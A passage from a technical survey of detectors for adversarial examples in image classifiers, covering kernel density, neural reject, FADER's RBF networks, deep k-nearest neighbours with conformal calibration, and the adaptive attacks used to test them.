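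High dimension also makes distance less informative. For two random points in a unit cube, the squared distance typically varies by about 21% around its mean in 32 dimensions, but by only 3% in 1,600. Real features are far from uniformly random, so the effect on them is weaker, but near and far prototypes still become harder to tell apart as the dimension grows.

Computational limits have influenced the choice of layers more than theory has. On MNIST, Sotgiu and colleagues used the last three layers. On CIFAR-10 they used three from the second half of the network, which they say was to keep the number of features reasonable. In the FADER experiments those layers had 4,096, 2,048 and 512 features, while the first layer of the same network produces more than 50,000. Nobody has shown that attacked images are easiest to recognise in the layers small enough to use.

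### Compressing a layer with t-SNE

One way around the problem of dimension is to compress each representation before measuring distances. Crecchi, Bacciu and Biggio (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples through Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction*, did this with t-SNE, a method mostly used to visualise complicated data. t-SNE converts the distances between points into probabilities that they are neighbours, both in the original space and on a two- or three-dimensional map. It then minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch, between the two sets of probabilities (*Trojan Attacks on Wireless Signal Classification with Adversarial Machine Learning*, 2019).

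The detector has a separate map for every class at every layer it uses, so a ten-class problem with four layers needs 40 maps. On each map, a density estimator estimates where clean members of the class lie. A new input receives one density score per class at each layer, and a combiner uses the way these scores change through the network. The true class's score stayed above 0.5 across successive layers for a clean digit but fell to slightly above zero for an attacked copy.

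Ordinary t-SNE has no rule for placing a new input, because it only finds coordinates for the points it starts with. Rerunning it with the new input included is slow and moves the other points. Crecchi, Bacciu and Biggio write that each map projects the new point, but they don't explain how. For t-SNE, they cite a 2009 paper by Laurens van der Maaten on a parametric version, which trains a neural network to compute map coordinates from the original features. This network can place any input immediately, but an attacker can also compute gradients through it, and it isn't guaranteed to place unfamiliar inputs away from familiar ones.

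t-SNE is designed to keep neighbours together and gives little weight to how far apart distant points are, which is a serious weakness in a detector that rejects by distance. Paiton and colleagues list the general faults of projecting high-dimensional data onto a plane: different points can share a location, distances become distorted, and the projection cannot be reversed. If an input far from all training data is projected into the middle of a cluster, the density estimator will give it a high score.

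Crecchi, Bacciu and Biggio found that a map learned from clean MNIST digits alone did not separate clean from adversarial inputs. The features did contain a difference, because a map learned from both clean and adversarial examples separated them, and did so better at deeper layers. They present their results as support for the manifold hypothesis, but the failure of the clean map suggests otherwise. If adversarial examples lay clearly outside the clean data, a faithful map of that data should have been enough.

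With maps trained on one strong static attack, the detector also caught three other static attacks. Average accuracy under attack stayed above 80% on MNIST and 70% on CIFAR-10, while the undefended networks' accuracy approached zero.

### Adversarial examples on the manifold

The assumption that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold is hard to test because the manifold of real photographs is unknown. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, therefore built a dataset with a known manifold. It contained the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. Every image on the manifold corresponds to a letter, a font and a setting of these transformations, so they could search for the point on the manifold closest to any attacked image.

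For ordinary attacks, the closest point on the manifold was almost always the original image. The attack had moved the image off the manifold nearly at right angles, so the distance to the manifold was about equal to the size of the change. A cruder test on EMNIST, a larger set of handwritten characters, gave the same result. This supports the assumption, but it also means that a very small attack moves the image only a very small distance from the manifold. A detector will miss the attack if the errors in its estimate of the manifold are larger than that distance.

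Stutz and colleagues then looked for attacks that stay on the manifold. They changed the underlying settings that generate an image, instead of its pixels, following the gradient towards a wrong answer. For real datasets, they approximated each class's manifold with generative networks. These on-manifold adversarial examples were harder to find, but they existed on every dataset. They looked like sensible edits, such as an 8 without its tail or a pullover without its collar. By definition, the true class must remain the most probable, so an edit that turns a 5 into a 6 does not count.

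No detector can catch such images by their distance from the manifold, which is zero. Stutz and colleagues defend the hypothesis by arguing that these images are ordinary mistakes on plausible data, and that more training images make them rarer. On this view, a detector need not reject them. That is reasonable for a system nobody attacks, but an attacker who searches for such mistakes will find them more often than they would occur by chance. The generative networks also only approximate the manifold, and the researchers admit that some of their examples lie slightly off it. This problem does not affect the letters, for which they knew the manifold exactly.

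Ordinary attacks have been found to leave the manifold of images, but this does not guarantee that a detector at a late layer will detect them. Most detectors measure distance between representations, and an image can leave the manifold of images while its representation stays close to the manifold of representations. In the iCub experiment, a camera would not produce the photograph of a detergent bottle with added noise, yet the image's fc7 features can lie among those of cups.

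Later work further weakens the link between attacks and the manifold. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) defines on- and off-manifold directions by how much the features vary along them, and connects vulnerability to how well the classes separate on the manifold. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, cite Stutz and colleagues as proof that the manifold hypothesis cannot be the full explanation. They propose instead that the set of images a network confidently assigns to a class is so large that every image is close to it.

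They measured the spread of this set with the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the variances along the principal directions. Three equal variances give 3, and variances of 1 and 0.1 give about 1.2. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, against about 10 for the natural images of a class. The researchers made their samples by altering random noise until the network was confident. Because random noise already varies in every direction, the high ratio may mostly reflect the noise. The result still shows that they could reach a confident answer from starting points all over image space.

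### Features from pretrained encoders

If the representation is at fault, a designer can take features from a different network, ideally one trained on far more data. Recent detectors often use CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images to give an image and a matching text similar vectors. The vector of a text can therefore serve as a class prototype.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection*, fine-tuned small additions to CLIP on 1,999 clean face images and 8,000 attacked ones. The detector then told clean from adversarial test images with at least 99.8% accuracy for each of eight static attacks. When it was trained on only one attack, accuracy fell to 94.5% on the least familiar of the others. The prototypes here are text vectors for "clean" and "adversarial", so the detector learns how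 attacks appear in CLIP's features rather than measuring how well an input fits its class. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) needs no training and compares each image with a fixed set of text prompts, relying on the fact that even small perturbations noticeably shift CLIP's vectors. The iCub features were also sensitive to small perturbations, but in that case the sensitivity helped the attacker.

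BEYOND, a 2024 detector by He and colleagues, uses a self-supervised encoder, a network trained without class labels. It checks whether an input and several altered copies have consistent representations, so the copies take the place of class prototypes. Yun and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 and found an AUROC of about 0.99 against static attacks. They then set the detector to a false rejection rate of 5% and used an attack with full knowledge of it. Accuracy was 88% when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.01, and 14% when the limit was 8/255, or about 0.03. The encoder has nearly 12 times as many parameters as the classifier it protects.

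More training data has not removed the weakness. Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it until CLIP's similarity to a caption such as "a photo of a bedroom" reached 0.6. Natural images typically score about 0.3 against such short captions, and unaltered noise scores about 0.25. A detector that accepts an image if it is similar enough to a class caption would accept the adjusted noise more readily than a real photograph. An upper limit on similarity would exclude these images, but an attacker could stop adjusting the noise at 0.3, the typical score of a natural image.

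## Kernel comparisons: densities, support vectors and learned prototypes

After choosing a layer, the designer must turn distances into support scores. Three of the detectors in the framework do this in nearly the same way. They center a Gaussian kernel on each prototype and score an input by summing the kernels' values at its representation. Each kernel has the value exp(−γd²), where d is the distance to the prototype and γ sets how quickly the value falls with distance. The Gaussian kernel is the standard example of a radial basis function.

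The detectors differ in which prototypes they keep and how much each one counts. The density detector of Feinman and colleagues keeps every training example of the predicted class and weights them equally. Neural reject, by Melis and colleagues, keeps some of the training examples from all classes, with unequal weights that can be negative. The RBF network in FADER has a small, fixed number of prototypes and learns their positions, widths and weights. For an input with representation z, the scores for class t are:

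| Detector | Score for class t | Sum runs over | Learned or tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | Σ exp(−‖z − z_i‖²/σ²) | all training examples of class t | σ |
| Neural reject | Σ α_i y_i exp(−γ‖z − z_i‖²) + b | support vectors from all classes | α_i, b, γ |
| FADER | Σ β_i exp(−γ_i‖z − μ_i‖²) + b | a fixed number of centres | μ_i, γ_i, β_i, b |

Here z_i is the representation of training example i, and the double bars stand for straight-line distance. In the second row, α_i is positive, and y_i is +1 if the example belongs to class t and −1 if it does not. Each class has its own weights and its own constant b, called the bias.

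The published density formula adds up the bumps without dividing by their number, so a single threshold makes inputs easier to accept for classes with more training examples. Crecchi and colleagues write the other two formulas inside a sign function, which returns only +1 or −1. A detector with a threshold of 0.67, as in their illustration, has to use the value before the sign is taken.

### Bandwidth

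The width of the bumps affects the result as much as the choice of prototypes. The density formula expresses this width as the bandwidth σ, while the other formulas use γ = 1/σ², so a small γ means a wide bump.

Take a class with training examples at 0, 2 and 4 on a line. A genuine new member of the class arrives at 1. An attacked image lands at 4.8, just beyond the last example, and an unrelated input lands at 10. The density scores depend on σ as follows:

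| Bandwidth σ | Genuine input at 1 | Attacked input at 4.8 | Unrelated input at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.037 | 0.077 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 1.663 | 0.996 | 0.000 |
| 20 | 2.973 | 2.923 | 2.545 |

With σ = 0.5, the bumps are so narrow that they leave gaps inside the class. The genuine input lies in a gap and scores less than the attacked one, which is closer to a single example, so any threshold that accepts the genuine input also accepts the attacked one. With σ = 2, the gaps fill in, and any threshold between 1.0 and 1.6 separates the genuine input from the others. With σ = 20, the bumps merge into a plateau, and even the unrelated input scores 86% as high as the genuine one.

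Feinman and colleagues suggest choosing the bandwidth that makes the training data most probable under the density estimate. The estimate at each example must leave out that example's own kernel, because otherwise the narrowest kernels would always give the highest probability. They also point out that a larger training set allows narrower kernels, since the gaps between examples shrink.

For neural reject, Melis and colleagues chose a single γ for all classes by three-fold cross-validation, keeping the value with the best accuracy. This procedure favors a γ that separates the known classes from each other. Wide bumps may do that well and still extend far into open space, which accuracy on clean images would not reveal. In the FADER experiments, the same kind of search gave γ = 0.01 for the last layer of the MNIST network, where a bump falls to half its height at a distance of 8.3. For ImageNet10,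 a set of photographs from ten ImageNet classes, it gave γ = 0.0001, and the half-height distance was 83. Whether a bump of that size fits a class tightly depends on how far apart the examples lie in the layer.

### Density around the predicted class

Feinman and colleagues assume that an attack pushes an image off its own class's part of the data manifold and across the decision boundary, but not all the way onto the wrong class's part. The image can then end up in one of three places.

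An adversarial image may be far from the wrong class's training examples, where the density is low, so the detector catches it. It may instead be close to those examples but far from the decision boundary, for instance in a pocket that the class curves around. Kernels centred on the examples around the pocket overlap inside it, which can make the density high, and there is no reason for the network's output to be uncertain either. Feinman and colleagues admit that this case is very difficult. The image may also be close to both the wrong class and the boundary. Density is a poor guide there too, but the output may be uncertain, because a slightly different network might well give a different answer.

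Their second measurement addresses this last case. It is the variation in the network's output when random units are switched off. Designers normally use this technique, called dropout, only during training. Feinman and colleagues left it on afterward, passed each input through the network 50 times and computed the variance of the softmax outputs. If an image gets 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8 for a class over four passes, the variance is 0.0025. If it gets 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.1, the variance is 0.125, fifty times as large. They justify the method with a result by Gal and Ghahramani, who showed that a network trained with dropout approximates a Bayesian model, in which the spread of the outputs expresses uncertainty.

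In a small preliminary experiment, they followed a few MNIST digits through an attack that alters the image step by step. The density for the true class fell, the density for the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed at about the step when the predicted label changed. This fits their view that an adversarial image moves away from one class and toward another.

The two measurements responded to different attacks. The clearest example comes from two versions of a step-by-step attack on a CIFAR-10 network, one that stopped as soon as the label flipped and one that continued well past the decision boundary. The table gives the share of attacked images that looked more suspicious than their originals.

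| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Higher uncertainty than the original | Lower density than the original |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at the boundary | 83.4% | 76.4% |
| Continues past the boundary | 4.0% | 98.8% |

The longer attack produced images on which the network's predictions were more stable than on the real photographs. A detector based on uncertainty alone would have rated nearly all of these images as safer than the originals, but they could be distinguished by their density.

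A logistic regression on both measurements reached an AUROC of 92.6% on MNIST, 90.2% on SVHN and 85.5% on CIFAR-10. It had to distinguish attacked images from both clean originals and copies with random noise of matching size. Without the noisy copies, a detector that flagged any disturbance would look good. Results varied considerably between attacks. The lowest figure on MNIST was 82.1%, for the attack that continues past the boundary, and the lowest on CIFAR-10 was 72.2%, for an attack that takes a single step along the gradient.

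All these figures are for the version of the detector that its designers trained on adversarial examples. They attacked every training image that the network classified correctly, using the same four methods as in the test, so the 92.6% measures how well the detector recognises static attacks of the kinds it was trained on. Logistic regression also gives each measurement a single weight with a fixed sign. Uncertainty rises under some attacks and falls under others, so either sign will be wrong for some of them.

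### From densities to support vectors

A density describes one class at a time, while neural reject uses the same bumps to separate each class from all the others. For each class, an SVM learns weights that give the class's own examples a score of at least +1 and all other examples a score of at most −1, with a penalty for each example that falls short. Examples that score beyond these marks get a weight of zero and drop out of the sum. The remaining examples are the support vectors, and most of them lie near the edge of a class or on the wrong side of it. From 10,000 training examples, the last-layer SVMs kept 736 support vectors on MNIST and 5,257 on CIFAR-10, where the classes are harder to separate.

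Melis and colleagues keep the threshold at zero and adjust the detector's strictness through the biases, since lowering a class's bias has the same effect as raising its threshold by the same amount. Later versions keep the biases the SVM learned and use one threshold θ for all classes. *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification* (Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues, 2025) uses this form to recognise 11 types of modulation, which are ways of encoding information in a radio wave. It sets the threshold so that the detector rejects 10% of the clean signals it would otherwise have classified correctly. The FADER experiments instead reject 10% of all clean inputs, which loses slightly fewer correct classifications because some of the rejected inputs would have been misclassified anyway.

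Sotgiu and colleagues chose Gaussian kernels so that each class's score would fall as an input moves away from that class's training data. This is true of the class's own bumps but not of the whole sum, because the support vectors of other classes have negative weights. In the earlier example with two prototypes, A is at (0, 0), B is at (4, 0) and γ is 0.5. If the score for A is A's bump minus B's bump minus 0.2, then at B's prototype it is 0.0003 − 1 − 0.2, or about −1.2. At (10, 0), much farther from A, both bumps are almost zero and the score has risen to about −0.2.

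### What remains far from the data

Far from every support vector, all the bumps vanish and each class's score is just its bias. A detector therefore rejects distant inputs in all directions only if every class has a bias below θ. If one class has a bias above θ, the detector assigns that class to all inputs that are far enough away instead of rejecting them.

*Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition* (Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues, 2016) proved that, with a threshold of zero, an SVM with a Gaussian kernel accepts a bounded region if and only if its bias is negative. When the bias is exactly zero, the outcome depends on whether the remaining sum approaches zero from above or below. Calling such SVMs "compact abating probability" models, as the iCub paper does, is therefore correct only if the condition on the bias holds, which has to be checked.

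The condition always fails when there are two classes and the threshold θ is zero, because the SVM that separates B from A is the SVM that separates A from B with all its signs reversed. If A has a bias of −0.2, B has a bias of +0.2, and every distant input gets a score of 0.2 for B. One of the two scores is positive almost everywhere, so the detector hardly ever rejects anything. In this example, it starts to enclose both classes only when θ exceeds 0.2.

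The bias is more often negative when there are more classes. Mendes Júnior and colleagues trained SVMs on 22 datasets, using between 3 and 12 known classes at a time, and counted how often the bias was negative. When each SVM separated one class from all the rest, as in neural reject, 98.5% of the biases were negative on average. When each SVM separated one class from one other, the share was 50.3%, about what the symmetry of the two-class case would suggest. In what they call an informal explanation, examples of the other classes tend to surround a single class, so the SVM has to close the region around it. They illustrate the exception with two compact classes inside a third that forms a ring. Nothing surrounds the ring, so its SVM has a positive bias and assigns everything outside the ring to that class.

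An average of 98.5% per classifier is less reassuring for a complete detector, which needs every one of its biases to be low enough. If exceptions occurred independently, a detector with ten classes would have about a 14% chance of containing at least one. The results are better on the datasets used to test neural reject, where 100% of the biases were negative on CIFAR-10 and 99.44% on MNIST. The MNIST figure would fit a single exception among 180 classifiers. A threshold θ above zero adds some protection, but designers usually derive θ from clean inputs alone, and it can be negative if many of those inputs have low scores.

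The check is easy because a ten-class detector with one layer has only ten biases to compare with θ. The only complication is that LibSVM, a widely used SVM library, stores the bias with the opposite sign. To guarantee that the bias b is negative, Mendes Júnior and colleagues add λb to the training objective and raise λ until it is. In an ordinary SVM, the positive and negative weights have equal totals. With the extra term, the positive total exceeds the negative one by λ, so classification depends more on closeness to the class's own examples and less on a constant that applies everywhere.

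### Learned centres

An SVM's prototypes must be training examples, and its bumps all have the same width. Both restrictions make it use more prototypes than the shape of the accepted region requires. Suppose a class has examples at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, with a bump of width σ = 1 on each and a threshold of 0.5. The sum exceeds the threshold between −2.87 and 2.87. A single bump at 0 with γ = 0.084 also falls to 0.5 at a distance of 2.87, so it accepts the same inputs with one prototype instead of five. In more dimensions a bump is still round, so a long or curved class would need several.

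An RBF network has this freedom. According to *Multi-layer Radial Basis Function Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Khanna, Ling and colleagues, 2025), such networks were popular in the 1990s, when designers usually trained them in stages. They first clustered the training examples and put a centre in the middle of each cluster. They then set the width of each bump from the distances between its centre and the members of the cluster, and finally fitted the weights by linear or logistic regression. The classes can share the centres because each class has its own weight for every centre.

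FADER learns the centres, widths and weights of its RBF network together by gradient descent. The designer fixes the number of centres in advance, whereas the number of support vectors in an SVM grows roughly in proportion to the training set. In Crecchi and colleagues' two-dimensional example with three classes, the SVM needed 34 support vectors but the RBF network needed only three centres, one for each class. The two detectors accepted similar-looking regions when each threshold was set to reject 10% of clean points.

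FADER states that RBF units make each class's score fall as the input moves away from that class's training data. But its formula includes a bias, so the condition on θ applies here too. Nobody has counted how often the condition holds for FADER's networks, and Mendes Júnior and colleagues' explanation for SVMs may not apply to a network trained differently.

Khanna and colleagues leave the bias out, so that all scores approach zero far from the data. They found, however, that gradient training can still defeat this purpose in two ways when a network has several RBF layers in sequence. In the first, the network puts no centres near one of the classes. The early layers output about zero for examples of that class, and a later layer places a centre at zero and gives it the missing class's label. The network then labels all training examples correctly, but it also assigns everything far from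 the data to that class with high confidence. In the second, the network learns at least one extremely wide bump in each layer, so that no input is far from all the centres.

As a remedy, they make each layer pass on a number that measures how close the input came to any centre. As this number approaches zero, it suppresses the outputs of all later layers. They also multiply each bump by the ratio of its current γ to its γ at the start of training. If γ falls to a hundredth of its starting value, the bump can reach a height of only 0.01, so widening it helps the network little.

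The first fault matters for detectors that inspect several layers, because the combiner in deep neural rejection and in its FADER version is a second stage of bumps on top of the first. If an input is far from the prototypes in every layer, the score matrix contains only biases. That matrix is an ordinary point in the combiner's input space and may lie close to one of the combiner's own prototypes, so an input that is extremely far from the prototypes in the first stage need not be far from those in the second. Whether the detector rejects the input depends on how the combiner scores that one point, which a designer could test directly.

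### What FADER saves

Crecchi and colleagues compared SVMs with RBF networks on three datasets, using each in neural reject (one layer) and deep neural rejection (three layers and a combiner). The time in the table is for classifying 5,000 images and includes running the protected network.

| Dataset | Detector | Prototypes | Memory | Clean accuracy | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | One layer, SVM | 736 | 188 KB | 0.984 | 0.67 |
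| MNIST | One layer, FADER | 10 | 3 KB | 0.985 | 0.57 |
| MNIST | Three layers, SVM | 14,567 | 43 MB | 0.961 | 5.28 |
| MNIST | Three layers, FADER | 560 | 4 MB | 0.989 | 2.05 |
| CIFAR-10 | One layer, SVM | 5,257 | 22 MB | 0.915 | 2.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | One layer, FADER | 100 | 410 KB | 0.911 | 1.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | Three layers, SVM | 25,555 | 311 MB | 0.913 | 16.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | Three layers, FADER | 1,000 | 22 MB | 0.892 | 4.89 |
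| ImageNet10 | One layer, SVM | 4,103 | 134 MB | 0.894 | 20.54 |
| ImageNet10 | One layer, FADER | 50 | 2 MB | 0.882 | 15.84 |
| ImageNet10 | Three layers, SVM | 18,957 | 571 MB | 0.894 | 73.34 |
| ImageNet10 | Three layers, FADER | 550 | 16 MB | 0.874 | 50.07 |

For one layer, the number of prototypes falls by a factor of 73 on MNIST, 52 on CIFAR-10 and 82 on ImageNet10. The MNIST detector has ten centres for ten classes. If these are spread evenly across the classes, each class has one, and the detector would be similar to one that measures distance to class means.

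Some entries in this table differ from the published ones because several printed totals for the three-layer detectors do not match the sum of their parts. On MNIST, the three layers have 2,304, 2,375 and 736 prototypes and the combiner has 9,152, for a total of 14,567. The paper gives 11,527, which is the sum of the second layer and the combiner alone. On ImageNet10, the parts add up to 18,957, but the printed total of 14,854 omits the last layer. The memory figures for these two detectors agree with the full sums, so the errors seem to be only in the addition. With the correct totals, FADER's reduction is larger, at 26-fold instead of 20-fold on MNIST and 34-fold instead of 27-fold on ImageNet10.

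On CIFAR-10 the error is in the opposite direction. In the preprint, Crecchi and colleagues gave the FADER version a total of 900 prototypes and calculated a 28-fold reduction. The journal version corrects the total to 1,000 but still reports a 28-fold reduction, which should be about 26-fold. It also lists 6 MB for the three-layer FADER detector on ImageNet10, but the detector's prototypes take up 16 MB at 8 bytes per number, the size used for all the other memory figures.

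#### Accuracy on clean images

The clean accuracies need a different kind of correction. All these detectors use a threshold that rejects 10% of clean inputs. If a rejected clean image counts as an error, as it does for Sotgiu and colleagues, accuracy cannot exceed 0.90, yet seven of the twelve values are above that limit, and those for MNIST are far above it. They must have been measured either before any rejection or on the accepted images only. For neural reject on MNIST, either reading implies that the share of all clean images the system accepts and labels correctly is between 0.88 and 0.90, compared with the printed 0.984.

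The figures still allow a comparison between the SVMs and the RBF networks if they were all computed in the same way. The RBF networks, which are smaller, do slightly better on MNIST. On the other two datasets they do worse, by 0.4 and 1.2 percentage points with one layer and by about 2 points with three. On CIFAR-10 the three-layer detector's error rate rises from 8.7% to 10.8%, so the paper slightly overstates its results when it says that FADER works "without sacrificing classification accuracy".

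Crecchi and colleagues chose the smallest number of centres that kept accuracy on clean test images comparable. This criterion has the same weakness as choosing γ by cross-validation. A network with too few centres might have to widen its bumps to cover a class, and would then accept more of the empty space around the class without losing accuracy on clean images. Only tests on unusual or attacked inputs can reveal this problem. Under adaptive attack, the one-layer FADER detectors did about as well as the SVMs.

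#### Why the time falls so little

The speed-ups are much smaller than the reductions in the number of prototypes. With one layer, the speed-up is 1.17-fold on MNIST, 2.03-fold on CIFAR-10 and 1.30-fold on ImageNet10. With three layers, it is 2.57-fold, 3.46-fold and 1.46-fold, respectively.

The speed-ups are modest largely because the protected network has to run in any case. It needs 0.56 seconds for 5,000 MNIST images, 1.21 for CIFAR-10 and 15.45 for ImageNet10. Subtracting this from the times on CIFAR-10 leaves 1.36 seconds for the one-layer SVM detector and 0.05 for its FADER replacement, a 28-fold reduction. On MNIST the same subtraction gives about a tenfold reduction. On ImageNet10 the FADER detector's remaining time, 0.39 seconds, is smaller than the variation between repeated runs, so the ratio is not meaningful. For a single layer, FADER therefore removes nearly all of the time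 that the detector adds, and the modest speed-ups mainly reflect that this time was not very large to begin with.

The speedups of the three-layer detectors are harder to explain. Excluding the network's own running time, these detectors become only 3.2, 4.3 and 1.7 times faster, although the stored data compared with each input shrinks by factors of 10, 14 and 35. On ImageNet10, the three-layer FADER detector stores an eighth as many numbers as the one-layer SVM detector but adds 35 seconds, while the SVM detector adds 5, so comparing inputs with prototypes cannot be what takes the time.

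The extra time may come from moving large representations from the graphics card to the CPU that runs the detectors. Alternatively, the software may run the network again for each layer it inspects. The three-layer FADER detectors take 3.7, 4.0 and 3.2 times as long as the network alone, which is roughly the time needed for three passes and some additional work. Crecchi and colleagues do not break the time down, so this explanation is a guess. If the software does rerun the network, reading all three layers in a single pass would save more time than any further reduction in prototypes.

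## Nearest neighbours and class means

A kernel detector scores an input by summing kernel functions centred on its prototypes. Other detectors count the labels of the input's nearest training examples or measure its distance to each class mean. Counting neighbours requires storing every training example, while using class means requires only one prototype per class.

### Counting neighbours at every layer

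Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, built a detector that looks for neighbours at every layer of a trained network. The designer first stores the representation of each training example at each layer. The designer also sets aside a calibration set, which consists of labelled inputs that the network did not train on. The detector then handles a new input in four steps:

1. At each layer, it finds the k training examples whose representations are closest to the input's.
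2. For each candidate class, it counts the neighbours at all layers that belong to some other class. This count is the nonconformity of the input with that class.
3. It compares the count with those of the calibration inputs, each computed for the input's true class. The share of calibration inputs with a count at least as high is the candidate's p-value.
4. It outputs the class with the highest p-value. That p-value is the prediction's credibility, and 1 minus the second-highest p-value is its confidence.

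Suppose the detector uses three layers and five neighbours at each, and someone has altered an image of class A so that the network classifies it as B. The 15 neighbours might have these labels:

| Layer | Neighbours from A | Neighbours from B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 7 | 8 |

For candidate B, 7 of the 15 neighbours have a different label. If 6 of 200 calibration inputs have a count of 7 or more, the p-value for B is 6/200, or 0.03. For candidate A, 8 neighbours have a different label. If 4 calibration inputs have a count of 8 or more, the p-value for A is 4/200, or 0.02. The detector outputs B with a credibility of 0.03 and a confidence of 0.98.

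Papernot and McDaniel describe confidence as how likely the prediction is to be correct, but here it is 0.98 even though the neighbours are almost evenly split. It is high only because the runner-up class also has little support. Credibility is more useful for rejection because it is low whenever no class has much support.

All candidate classes share the same calibration counts, so the class with the most neighbours has the highest p-value, apart from ties. Calibration therefore affects whether the system rejects an input, but it rarely affects which label the system chooses. In the FADER notation, the p-values are the combiner's output.

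The detector measures closeness by the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths, so a representation of (100, 0) has the same neighbours as one of (1, 0). This adds to the weakness noted earlier, that neighbour counts can fail to reflect how far an input is from the training data.

### What calibration guarantees

The p-values come from conformal prediction, a statistical method whose guarantee requires only that the new input and the calibration inputs come from the same source. If a clean image joins the 200 calibration images, each of the 201 images is equally likely to have the highest nonconformity with its true class, the second highest, and so on. The new image's true class gets a p-value of 0.03 or less only if at most six calibration images have a nonconformity at least as high. The new image is then among the top seven of 201, which has a probability of at most 7/201,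 or 3.5%.

Credibility is the highest p-value of any class, so it is never lower than the true class's p-value. A detector that rejects inputs with a credibility of 0.03 or less therefore rejects at most 3.5% of clean inputs on average. This limit holds even for a poor network, but it is an average over all inputs, so the detector may reject members of an unusual class much more often.

The guarantee limits false rejections but does not ensure that the detector catches any adversarial examples. The limit would still hold if random numbers replaced the neighbour counts, but the detector would be useless.

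The guarantee assumes that an input is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. An attacker who has studied the detector can break this assumption by changing an image until its count is low. In the example, suppose further changes raise the number of neighbours from B to 13. Only two neighbours then disagree, and if 90 of the 200 calibration inputs have a count of at least two, credibility rises from 0.03 to 0.45. The guarantee never covered this p-value, because it applies only to an input's true class and B is the wrong class.

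### The original tests

Papernot and McDaniel used 75 neighbours per layer and 750 to 850 calibration inputs. On clean images, the detector's labels were about as accurate as the network's (99.1% against 99.2% on MNIST). Credibility was low on unfamiliar images. On pictures of letters, the MNIST detector's mean credibility was 6%, while the network's mean softmax confidence was 33%.

They then tested three static attacks. One takes a single step along the gradient, another takes many small steps, and the third searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The table shows the share of attacked images that the network alone and then the detector labelled correctly, without any rejection. GTSRB is a set of traffic sign photographs in 43 classes.

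| Dataset | Single step | Many steps | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 27.1% → 54.9% | 0.7% → 16.8% | 0.7% → 94.4% |
| SVHN | 9.3% → 28.6% | 4.7% → 17.9% | 4.7% → 80.5% |
| GTSRB | 12.3% → 22.3% | 6.5% → 13.6% | 3.0% → 74.5% |

The detector recovers the true label when the neighbours in early layers still belong to the true class and outnumber those from wrong classes in later layers. This works well against the attack that makes the smallest change, which stops as soon as the network's answer flips, but badly against the multi-step attack, which can continue well past the decision boundary.

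Papernot and McDaniel report that most attacked GTSRB images had a credibility below 0.5. By the calibration argument, though, a threshold of 0.5 could reject up to about half of all clean inputs, so this result does not show that a practical threshold would catch the attacks.

Papernot and McDaniel also tried an adaptive attack. For each image, the attack found the training image of another class with the closest first-layer representation, then altered the original image to match that representation. They hoped that similar first-layer features would lead to similar neighbours at every later layer. The attack changed the detector's label for 19.6% of MNIST images when each pixel could change by at most 0.3, and for 70.0% of SVHN images when the limit was 0.1. They argue that the successful images were ambiguous or looked like the wrong class, so a person might also have misread them.

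### Stronger attacks on neighbour counts

This adaptive attack was weaker than it needed to be. It pulled the image towards a single training example at a single layer, although an attacker only needs most of the neighbours to come from the wrong class. Attacking the neighbour counts directly is difficult because a tiny change to the image usually leaves every count the same, so there is no gradient to follow.

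Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, replaced the abrupt cutoff between neighbours and non-neighbours with a smooth curve. Their attack selects training examples from a wrong class and measures their distance from the altered image at each layer. Each example gets a penalty that rises from near 0 to near 1 as this distance passes the typical distance of a k-th neighbour. The attack then uses the gradient to reduce the total penalty, which moves the image towards many examples at several layers at once.

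They compared the two attacks on a reimplementation of the MNIST detector, which labelled 98.83% of clean digits correctly with a mean credibility of 0.66. The table gives the mean credibility over the successful attacks.

| Attack | Limit on the change | Correct labels | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching one example | 0.2 per pixel | 88.91% | 0.08 |
| Smoothed neighbour count | 0.2 per pixel | 17.44% | 0.10 |
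| Matching one example | L2 norm of about 3.5 | 50.04% | 0.14 |
| Smoothed neighbour count | L2 norm of about 3.5 | 0.59% | 0.38 |

The new attack succeeded on all images at a limit of 0.3 per pixel, the same limit at which Papernot and McDaniel's attack had succeeded on 19.6%.

These figures ignore rejection. With a credibility threshold of 0.1, Sitawarin and Wagner found that 28% of the adversarial examples escaped rejection at a limit of 0.2 and 43% at 0.3. If those shares refer to the misclassified images, accuracy under attack was about 77% and 57%, compared with 17.44% and zero without rejection. However, the attack did not try to raise credibility, so an attacker who knew the rejection rule would probably do better.

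The threshold also reduced accuracy on clean digits to 91.15%, which Sitawarin and Wagner consider very low for MNIST. The choice of threshold explains a loss of this size, because under conformal calibration a threshold of 0.1 can reject about 10% of clean inputs, the same share as in the FADER experiments.

In a second study, Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, looked for the smallest change that would alter the label. Their improved attack regularly updates its choice of training examples and its distance threshold as the image moves. It also makes several attempts, some of which start from images of the wrong class. The mean L2 norm of the changes it needed on MNIST gives a rough ranking:

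| Model | Mean change |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1.40 |
| Deep k-nearest neighbours on that network | 1.75 |
| Nearest neighbours on raw pixels | 2.19 |
| Deep k-nearest neighbours on an adversarially trained network | 2.46 |
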